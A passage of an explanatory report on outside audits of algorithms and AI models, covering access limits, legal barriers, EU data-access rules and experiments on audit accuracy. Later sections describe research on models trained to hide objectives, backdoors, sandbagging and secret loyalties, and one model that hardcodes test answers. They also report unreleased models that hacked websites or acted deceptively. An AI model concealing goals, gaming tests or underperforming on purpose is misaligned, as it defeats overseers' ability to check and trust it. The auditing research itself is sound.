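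Hidden inputs complicate this, because the person with the higher score might have given worse answers to questions that aren't in the records. But if the hidden inputs can only raise a score, they can explain a surprisingly high score and not a surprisingly low one. Rudin and colleagues found several people with long criminal histories and the lowest possible violent-risk score of 1. One had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon.

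Someone may have entered these people's histories wrongly or left them out, or COMPAS may give past violence very little weight. The researchers couldn't tell from the records which was true. Anyone with access to a defendant's completed questionnaire could first check whether it lists the arrests.

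## How do organisations limit what outsiders can test?

Organisations can prevent outsiders from querying a system, limit how many queries they can send or by what means, or keep the list of inputs secret. They can also withhold a model's weights and input data. Northpointe knew the COMPAS weights, but Rudin and colleagues had neither the weights nor most of the questionnaire answers. When a public agency buys its system from a company, the agency may know little more than the tester does.

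### Systems that outsiders cannot query

SyRI was a Dutch government system that combined tax, benefits, housing, debt and other records to flag people at higher risk of committing fraud. Outsiders could not enter an invented person and see whether SyRI flagged them. The government also refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, even to the court in The Hague that heard a challenge from civil-rights groups. The two sides disagreed about what kind of system SyRI was, and the judges wrote that they could not check the government's account. In February 2020 they ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because nobody outside the government could verify how the system worked.

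Sometimes outsiders don't know there is a system to test. The New Orleans police had worked with the data-analysis company Palantir on predictive policing for six years before The Verge, a news site, reported it in 2018. According to Nieman Lab's *Holding algorithms (and the people behind them) accountable is still tricky* (2018), key members of the city council had not known about the partnership. Several defence lawyers had never heard of it either, including some whose clients the police had identified partly with Palantir's software.

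Operators can also close an interface that outsiders already use. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, writes that X withdrew its free API for academic researchers in 2023. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for studying its platforms, the following year. Researchers who relied on either could no longer repeat their earlier studies in the same way.

### Bans and limits on collecting data

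In March 2020 AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, began studying how Instagram decides which posts to show first. About 1,500 volunteers installed a browser add-on that copied the posts in their feeds to the group's database. AlgorithmWatch concluded that Instagram probably encouraged people to post pictures showing their bodies in particular ways, and that politicians probably reached more people with posts without text. Facebook, which owned Instagram, denied both claims and called the research flawed, but did not list the flaws.

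In May 2021 Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that its add-on broke Facebook's terms of service, which prohibit automated data collection, and that it would move to "more formal engagement" if they did not resolve the matter. The group took this as a threat to sue. It ended the project in July and deleted the data because it could not risk a court case against a trillion-dollar company. Facebook therefore never had to show in court that its terms covered volunteers sharing their own feeds. The deletion also made it harder to check whether the findings were flawed, although the project's media partners kept anonymised copies.

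Terms of service are contracts, so a tester who breaks them usually risks a ban or a lawsuit. In the US, testers have also feared prison. The Tow Center report warned journalists about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, under which a court had sentenced Andrew Auernheimer to 41 months. Auernheimer had written a script to collect customer data that AT&T had accidentally exposed on a public website. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state.

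In 2020 a federal judge considered a plan by researchers, including Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, who had worked on the Uber study, to test job sites for discrimination with fake accounts. The sites' terms prohibited such accounts. The judge ruled that breaking the terms in this way would not be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the ruling did not stop the sites from banning the researchers' accounts.

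Query limits can also rule out some kinds of test. Wang and colleagues kept to 150 queries every three hours on chatbots' websites. At that pace, the 30,000 random queries needed to look for a 1-in-10,000 fault would take 25 days. Someone comparing two popular products could still work comfortably within the limit.

### Secret formulas and vendors' systems

Trade secrecy often leaves the outputs visible but hides the formula, the inputs or both. Chicago police gave people a score meant to estimate their risk of being involved in a shooting. The Illinois Institute of Technology, a private university, had developed the algorithm, so public-records law did not clearly cover it, and journalists sued to see it.

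The journalist Rob Arthur worked around the problem by using about 400,000 records of arrest information and scores, which the city had released to other news organisations. Nieman Lab reports that his linear model predicted the scores with an R² of 0.98. The city said it had held back some of the variables, but Arthur believed it had released them all.

An R² of 0.98 doesn't settle this disagreement. Suppose a missing input moved the scores of 1% of people by 1.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread). That would be a large change for those people, but it would account for only about 2% of the variance. Arthur's model is good evidence that the score was mostly a simple sum of known facts, but weaker evidence that nothing else affected it.

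A vendor's secrecy can also prevent the agency that uses its system from testing it. Houston's school district rated teachers with value-added scores, like those in New York, and used the scores to help decide whom to dismiss. The software company SAS calculated the scores and treated its equations and code as trade secrets. When teachers sued, the district conceded that they could not verify or replicate their own scores, and it did not check the scores itself. Even a known mistake was hard to fix, because recalculating one teacher's score could change everyone else's.

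In May 2017 a federal judge let the teachers go to trial on their claim that this denied them a fair procedure. The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers using scores they could not verify.

### Operators' reasons, and the replies

Facebook also objected to the Instagram project on privacy grounds. Volunteers' feeds contained pictures of people who had not agreed to take part, so Facebook said the project violated the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. AlgorithmWatch replied that its server deleted such data on arrival, as anyone could see from the published code. This only partly answers the objection, because the data still left the volunteer's computer. An add-on that removed this data before sending anything would have been safer.

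Facebook had a weaker case against the Ad Observatory at New York University, which used a similar add-on to study advertising. Facebook shut down the researchers' accounts in 2021, citing a privacy order from the FTC. The FTC called that claim "inaccurate" and said it supported the project.

Platforms made a broader version of the privacy argument when the EU was drafting its rules on researcher access, saying that their data was highly sensitive and that researchers would handle it carelessly. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which contains notes on a keynote by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS, reports the critics' reply that the same platforms regularly sell such data. These sales make it hard to believe that platforms are simply protecting their users, but they don't show that researchers would keep the data safe. Requiring researchers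 to meet security conditions is a better answer to that worry.

Security is a good reason to restrict tests that look like attacks. Someone checking whether a chatbot will help write malware sends the same queries as a criminal would, and an operator who sees only the queries can't tell them apart. In 2024 a group of AI researchers published an open letter asking companies for a "safe harbour", a promise not to ban or sue people who test models in good faith. If a company decides who qualifies, it can exclude its critics, so an independent body would have to vet the testers.

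The Dutch government kept SyRI's indicators secret because it thought people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. The Tow Center report takes this kind of objection to disclosure seriously, since publishing the details of Google's ranking could help spammers reach the top of the results. The objection matters more when people can easily change the input. A website owner can add keywords in minutes, but a defendant cannot become older at will to get a lower COMPAS score. Some changes in behaviour are also welcome, as when a driver slows down to get cheaper insurance. Where secrecy is necessary, an operator could still show the details to an outside auditor who agrees not to publish them.

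Operators also want to keep competitors from copying their work. Tramèr and colleagues showed that precise outputs can be enough to reproduce a simple model, so this concern is reasonable. However, a company can explain a good deal without giving away its code. The Tow Center report suggests that a company could disclose the inputs, ranking criteria, error rates and possible biases in the training data.

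The Houston judge said that SAS could keep its formula secret, but that the school district, as a public agency, should then not base high-stakes decisions about people's jobs on it. This seems right, since a teacher can't choose another district's formula the way a shopper can choose another shop.

### Public-records requests

Freedom-of-information laws let anyone ask a public body for its documents. Robert Brauneis of George Washington University and Ellen Goodman of Rutgers tested how well this works for algorithms, sending 42 requests about six prediction programs to agencies in 23 US states. Nieman Lab gives the results for 41 of them:

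| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agency said it had no relevant material | 12 |
| It replied at first, then did not follow through | 7 |
| It never replied | 6 |
| It provided some material | 6 |
| It sent its non-disclosure agreement with the vendor | 5 |
| It asked for more money than the researchers could pay | 3 |
| The request got caught up in the courts | 2 |

Only six requests, or one in seven, produced anything about the algorithms, and some of that was email correspondence. The 12 agencies that said they had no relevant material may have been telling the truth, because an agency that buys a finished score may never receive documents about how the vendor calculates it.

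The US Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and many states have similar exemptions. In 2019 the Supreme Court made the federal exemption easier to use by ruling that an agency does not have to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. Requesters can sometimes avoid the exemption by asking for past inputs and outputs, the kind of record Arthur used in Chicago, instead of the formula. They can then study only the cases the agency recorded, because they can't test inputs of their own.

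### Volunteers, courts and regulators

People affected by a system can often donate what they received from it, as ProPublica's readers did with campaign emails and Groundwork Collaborative's volunteers did with prices. An operator can block an automated add-on more easily than it can stop people from forwarding emails or taking screenshots. But these manual methods take more of each volunteer's time, so they suit short investigations better than long ones like the Instagram project, which ran for 16 months.

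A lawsuit can force an operator to produce documents, but judges often limit who may see them, so an expert might learn how a system works and be unable to publish it. Secrecy can also count against the operator, though a successful challenge may not help testers learn the rule. The government lost the SyRI case without revealing its risk model, and Houston's teachers got their settlement without the public seeing SAS's formula.

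In February 2025, the EU's highest court ruled on the case of an Austrian customer whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court said that people in this position have a right to an explanation of which of their data the system used and how. If a company says the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

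Regulators can demand documents without a lawsuit, as the FTC did when it studied how retailers set prices. But the FTC decides what to publish, and evidence it collects for a possible lawsuit may stay confidential for years.

### Researcher access in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from the largest online platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million users in the EU. Article 40 of the act offers two routes:

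| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Where researchers apply | The platform itself | A national regulator |
| Who can apply | Researchers, including those at non-profits | Researchers affiliated with a research organisation |
| Example | An API for public posts | Records of experiments on users |

On both routes, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and study "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* says applicants for non-public data must also promise to publish their results free of charge. The requirement to belong to a research organisation excludes most journalists.

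Agence Europe's *qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data* (2025) reports that the detailed rules for access to non-public data took effect on 29 October 2025. Researchers can get help from the regulator in their own country, but the regulator in the country where the platform is established decides. For most platforms that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. If it approves an application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data. A platform that wants to delay then has several opportunities. Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a law firm's guide, lists them as asking for changes, entering mediation, or appealing under Irish law if the platform thinks the researcher has no right to any data.

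Applicants also have to specify data they have never seen. Platforms must publish catalogues of what they hold, but Bruns describes these as underdeveloped and superficial so far. A researcher who doesn't think to ask for something won't get it, which is much like the problem of listing candidate inputs. Researchers have asked for data about platforms' own A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of a feature. Such data could reveal hidden inputs like Instacart's price groups.

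Progress has been slow. Regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Matheson mentions a report that the Irish regulator had rejected one application. In mid-September, more than ten months after the rules took effect, Weller said in a talk that regulators had not approved any.

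Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) had written earlier that month, in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, that AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access for its investigation of whether AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, keep people from visiting news sites. But AlgorithmWatch announced only that it had made a request, so Weller's account is probably correct.

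The Commission has done more to enforce access to public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, in its first decision that a company had broken the act. Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* lists three violations: misleading blue checkmarks, an inadequate advertising archive and obstacles to research. X's terms barred researchers from scraping (automatically collecting) public information, and its official application process added further hurdles.

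X had 90 working days to fix the problems with its archive and researcher access, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The European Commission has opened several other proceedings over public data and accepted commitments from the shopping site AliExpress.

The X decision will make it harder for large platforms to use a blanket ban on scraping to stop qualified researchers from collecting public posts. It may not protect a project like AlgorithmWatch's, because a volunteer's personal feed might not count as public. Platforms and researchers still disagree about what does.

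### Access to AI models

Anyone can query a public chatbot, but outsiders who want to test a model before its release, or see more than its answers, usually need a contract with the developer. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a US government institute test major new models before and after release. Private evaluators make similar agreements. When METR, a non-profit evaluator, tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let it see the model's reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report.

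Access agreements with developers can give evaluators information that no number of ordinary queries would provide. But the developer chooses the evaluators, sets the conditions and can decline to invite them back. An evaluator who depends on continued access also has a reason to avoid offending the developer, even if the contract lets them publish freely.

The law gives outside evaluators few rights. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a new model's risks, but doesn't require them to involve any. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, or independent experts it appoints, evaluate general-purpose models with access through an API or to the source code. Under the act as passed in 2024, these powers start in August 2026. They don't give access to evaluators the Commission hasn't appointed.

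ChatGPT will also come under the Digital Services Act's access rules. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated it as a very large online search engine because its search function had 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that the new obligations start in January 2027. Researchers will then be able to request internal data about ChatGPT, for example to study how it chooses and ranks the websites it cites. It is less clear whether they can request data about conversations that don't involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the Commission hasn't decided whether it does.

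The FTC went straight to the developers' internal records. On 14 October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena that an agency can use to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents about

- security incidents
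- safeguards
- marketing
- privacy policies

The demands followed several incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively during testing. Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering this behaviour, because they could not query the models. The FTC was looking for possible violations of consumer protection law, which covers unfair or deceptive practices. The marketing material is relevant because investigators can compare a company's public statements about safety with its own records.

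*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the FTC. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson told Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, that people at other AI companies had received such demands too, but did not name them. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. If Anthropic changes its models, some of the documents the FTC collects will describe models that people no longer use.

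## How much do access limits change the findings?

Outsiders with limited data usually can't tell how far off their findings are, because they have no better audit to compare them with. Researchers can measure the error by building a system themselves, auditing it with complete data, and then repeating the audit with some of the data withheld.

### One model, three levels of access

Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, did this for two models. One used records of 25,835 people on parole in the US state of Georgia to predict who would reoffend within three years. The other used survey data on 221,702 low-income people in New York State to predict who had public health insurance. The researchers trained each model on 70% of the records, kept the rest for auditing, and simulated three levels of access:

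| Access | What the testers receive | Similar real case |
|---|---|---|
| Group totals | Counts of right and wrong predictions for each group | A 2021 investigation of fraud detection in Dutch childcare benefits |
| Records with predictions | Each person's inputs, outcome and prediction, or the chance to query the model | ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS |
| Records without predictions | Inputs and outcomes, plus the type of model and its settings, so that testers can train a copy | A 2023 audit of a French welfare fraud model |

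For the parole model, they measured disparity with the *statistical parity difference*:

share of Black people predicted not to reoffend − share of white people predicted not to reoffend

A value of 0 means both groups get the favourable prediction equally often. If the shares are 53% and 60%, the difference is −0.07. This measure does not depend on whether the predictions were right, which is useful when racial bias in policing makes the recorded outcomes unreliable. For the insurance model, the researchers used the *average odds difference*, which does depend on outcomes. It is the average of the gap between the groups in how often the model correctly predicts insurance and the gap in how often it wrongly predicts it.

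Both models had small racial disparities, so to test large ones as well, the researchers made versions of the data in which they changed people's recorded race based on the model's predictions for them.

The researchers audited each model many times with complete data to get a 95% range for the disparity, then counted how often estimates from poorer data fell within that range. This is a strict standard, because an estimate can fall outside the range and still correctly show which group is worse off.

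### Small samples, blanks and artificial records

Group totals stayed reliable even after the researchers added random noise to protect privacy, unless the noise was very heavy or the sample was small. But a tester who has only totals can't investigate what causes a disparity.

Estimates from small samples were right on average but varied widely. When the true difference was −0.07, more than 10% of 1,000-person samples and 25% of 500-person samples gave a positive number, which would suggest that the model slightly disadvantaged white people.

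Testing with a trained copy of the model was about as reliable as testing with the real predictions when the final samples were the same size, but training the copy uses most of the records. For the parole model, testers would have needed about 2.6 times as many records to match the complete audit closely. They would also have needed to know the model's type and settings, which an uncooperative operator is unlikely to reveal.

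Missing values distorted the estimates more when they were concentrated in one group. The researchers deleted values of the five most important inputs, but only for the disadvantaged group. For testers who could query the model, deleting 1% of these values left an average of 72% of estimates within the range found with complete data. Deleting 5% left 37%, and deleting 20% left 6%. The missing values made small disparities look larger and large ones look slightly smaller.

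The worst results came from *synthetic data*, artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones. Operators may prefer to share these because no record describes a real person. For the large disparities, every program the researchers tried gave estimates that were too low and outside the complete-data range. One program, PrivBayes, made the model look fair regardless of the true disparity.

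### Missing inputs can hide a large disparity

Zaccour and colleagues also removed whole inputs before querying the models. These are the shares of estimates that stayed within the complete-data range:

| Model and true disparity | 1 input removed | 6 removed | 12 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parole, small | 93% | 92% | 54% |
| Parole, large | 12% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Insurance, small | 61% | 5% | under 1% |
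| Insurance, large | 51% | under 1% | under 1% |

Each model had 18 inputs, which the researchers removed in order from least to most important. The paper's table lists the number removed, so "12 removed" means that only the six most important inputs remained. The graphs use different labels, where "F14" means that five inputs, 14 to 18, are missing.

The researchers judged the parole model's estimates usable until five to seven weak inputs were missing, even though its 12% looks alarming. For the insurance model, the limit was two or three weak inputs. Removing a single important input could mislead a tester.

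The error arises when testers query a model with incomplete records. If an operator instead shares predictions that it made with every input, deleting some inputs from the shared file doesn't change the disparity.

Missing inputs usually make a large disparity look smaller, and the shop's list of phone sales near the rival shows why. Older customers on that list paid $3.20 more on average, only because more of them had bought from the shop before. Suppose a tester submits the same customers to the shop's pricing system but leaves past purchases blank. If the system treats a blank as "new customer", everyone gets a price of $100 and the gap disappears.

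A missing input can also make a disparity look larger. If older customers tended to live closer to the rival, they would pay the distance charge less often, which would offset some of the $3.20. Leaving out distance would then increase the gap.

The experiment's design caused some of the shrinkage. In the large-disparity versions, the researchers tied race to the model's original predictions, so anything that changed those predictions weakened the tie. A real disparity would shrink only if the missing inputs were among its causes.

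Testers who don't know which inputs the model uses can't tell when one is missing altogether, although they can count their records and see blank values. They may then confidently report a small disparity when the real one is large. Ashby's check for contradictory answers may not reveal the missing input, because the system may fill it in the same way every time.

### Querying with the wrong population

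A tester who knows every input can still get the wrong answer by choosing unrepresentative people. Suppose a lender approves half of its ordinary applicants, regardless of sex. For applicants over 100 years old, it approves every man and rejects every woman, but nobody that old ever applies. A tester invents a set of applicants, and 10% of them are over 100. The approval rates are then

- men: 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 100% = 55%
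- women: 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 0% = 45%

The tester reports a gap of 10 percentage points, although the lender's real applicants experience none. Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) use a similar construction in *P2NIA* to prove that the error can be as large as the difference between the two populations, which is 10% here.

In a more realistic example, they trained a model on data from California to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and compared how often it predicted this for men and for women. The true gap was 0.01. When they audited it with data on people from other states, the estimates of the gap were wrong by about 0.13 on average. Data from Nebraska, the Dakotas, Wyoming, Idaho or Utah would have led a tester to conclude wrongly that the gap exceeded 0.2, a common limit.

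The estimate from Utah correctly describes how the model would treat people in Utah. The tester makes a mistake if they present it as a finding about the people the operator serves, as with the $2 and $6 effects of using a phone in the shop. More queries from the same wrong population don't help.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that the operator run the model on its own data and release a noisy or synthetic version of the results. Their approach gave accurate estimates, whereas the synthetic data in *Access Denied* did not, probably because two of their three methods deliberately preserve the relationship between a person's group, outcome and prediction. General-purpose programs for generating synthetic data may lose that relationship.

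However, the testers must say in advance which group they want to study, and must trust the operator not to alter the results. The comparison with ordinary querying was also too favourable to the new method, because the simulated outsider chose each characteristic uniformly at random, when a real one could at least have used census data.

### The case for looking inside

These errors came from not knowing enough about the people and their inputs. Testers may also want access to the model itself. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that testers need inside access, which means being able to examine a model's weights and internal activity and to train it further.

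They mainly argue that an AI model has too many possible inputs to test, so testers have to guess which ones might cause trouble. Testers can easily miss a *backdoor*, for example, which is harmful behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. An operator who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. And if a chatbot gives a harmless answer, testers may not be able to tell from queries whether the model is safe or a separate filter blocked something dangerous.

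Access to a model's internals makes the search for failures more efficient. Testers can calculate *gradients*, which show how much a small change to each part of the input would change the output, and use them to move towards a failure instead of guessing. They can also train the model on a few new examples to see whether a dangerous ability that the developer suppressed comes back.

Casper and colleagues add that queries can prove that a problem exists but can't rule one out. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a chatbot tailors its answers to a user's politics. If nothing in the model's internal activity distinguishes conservative from liberal users, that is better evidence that it doesn't than any number of unbiased answers. This is reasonable in principle, but they acknowledge that the tools for finding such information are imperfect and might miss a distinction the model makes.

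*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least query access, because queries show how the system behaves. This holds only if the tester queries the version that people use. The paper doesn't contradict Casper and colleagues, who want inside access in addition to queries.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to seek high scores from the system that graded it in training, even by exploiting that system's flaws, and to conceal this objective. Four teams with different kinds of access then audited the model without knowing what to look for. Three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This shows that an audit can uncover a concealed objective, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from differences in skill.

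Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent, which can repeat an audit many times with no memory of earlier attempts. They trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and not to disclose it. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per investigation.

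With ordinary chat, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tools also used only queries. With one, the agent had the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, while a second AI model wrote many varied openings, and success rose to 58.0%. A similar tool, which supplied the first words of the model's answer, reached 51.6%. Without the second model's help, these techniques did no better than chat.

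Tools that used a model's internals gave mixed results. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the models trained most strongly against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. One tool altered a model's internal activity to make it more honest, and the success rate fell to 22.3% overall. The altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort investigating those faults.

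Even accurate evidence didn't always help. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the expected test answers. A tool that looked inside the model revealed activity related to programming competitions, but the investigating agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and didn't check for cheating. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far behind current models, so a stronger one might make better use of the same evidence.

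The most successful tools need more than public access, though much less than the weights, so these results don't show that an ordinary outsider does better than someone with inside access. Chatbot websites don't normally let users write the start of the model's answer or bypass the chat format. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, also got their best results from such techniques, although tools that need inside access helped too.

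Other evidence supports Casper and colleagues. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), queries were not enough for a team to identify models that deliberately hid their abilities. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), query-based audits never detected that a model secretly favoured a particular party unless the tester knew which party it was. This is the problem of rare behaviour again, since few queries would happen to mention that party.

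### When inside access helps

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested more precisely what inside tools add. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed inputs. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of them. Some models had learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some had no training in explaining themselves. An AI agent saw ten random queries and had to predict the model's other decisions:

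| What the agent saw | No training to explain | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Queries and the model's explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Queries and a gradient-based tool | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Queries and the logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |

When a model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked best. Otherwise, the gradient-based tool was the most useful, adding about four or five points over using queries alone. The *logit lens*, which translates a model's internal activity partway through its calculation into words, added almost nothing.

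A gradient shows whether changing an input would change the decision, which is the information the agent needed. The logit lens mostly showed which inputs the model was reading, and the model reads all ten whether or not they affect the decision. Access to the model's internals therefore helps only if the tool picks out the activity that affects the decision.

A tester who can choose queries can get much of the same information by changing one input and watching the output, but the agent in this experiment couldn't choose its queries. With only three queries, the gradient-based tool led by about ten points when explanations were missing or false, and its lead shrank with more queries. This fits the study of stroke models, in which an AI auditor could freely query the models with invented patients and access to the weights made almost no difference.

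The test models may also have made some inside tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that training the hidden rules into the models had damaged their general abilities. They retrained 80 of the models with a gentler method, and the logit lens improved most on those whose abilities recovered most. They also planted biases in medical models and had an AI agent look for the biases. All three inside tools they tried helped the agent find a bias about patients' race, but one made a bias about age harder to find. Queries alone worked best when the model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning.

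Inside access is most valuable when queries are scarce or the model's explanations can't be trusted. It should also help testers find triggers they would never guess, though a tool that produces many false leads can cancel the benefit.

### What the weights leave out

If the shop with eight prices published its formula, everyone would know that returning customers on phones pay $8 more. They still wouldn't know whether the shop recognises those customers by their accounts, their payment cards or data bought from another company.

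A model's weights have the same limitation. They determine what the model does with each input, but they don't contain the values the operator supplies when someone uses it. If Northpointe had published the COMPAS weights, Rudin and colleagues would have known how much each subscale counted, but would still have lacked most defendants' answers. A chatbot's weights don't include its system prompt or what it has stored about a user.

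Casper and colleagues draw a related distinction between access to a model and *outside-the-box* access, which covers documents, training data and details of how the operator uses the system. They say testers need outside-the-box access to evaluate data, even if their access to the model is unrestricted. They mostly discuss training data, but testers need the same kind of access to learn what data the system receives in use.

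The Tow Center report suggested that operators disclose a list of their inputs. Operators could also say where each input comes from and how the system handles blanks. In the parole and insurance audits, testers would have learned from such a list that their records were incomplete, but they would still have needed the missing values to measure the disparity.
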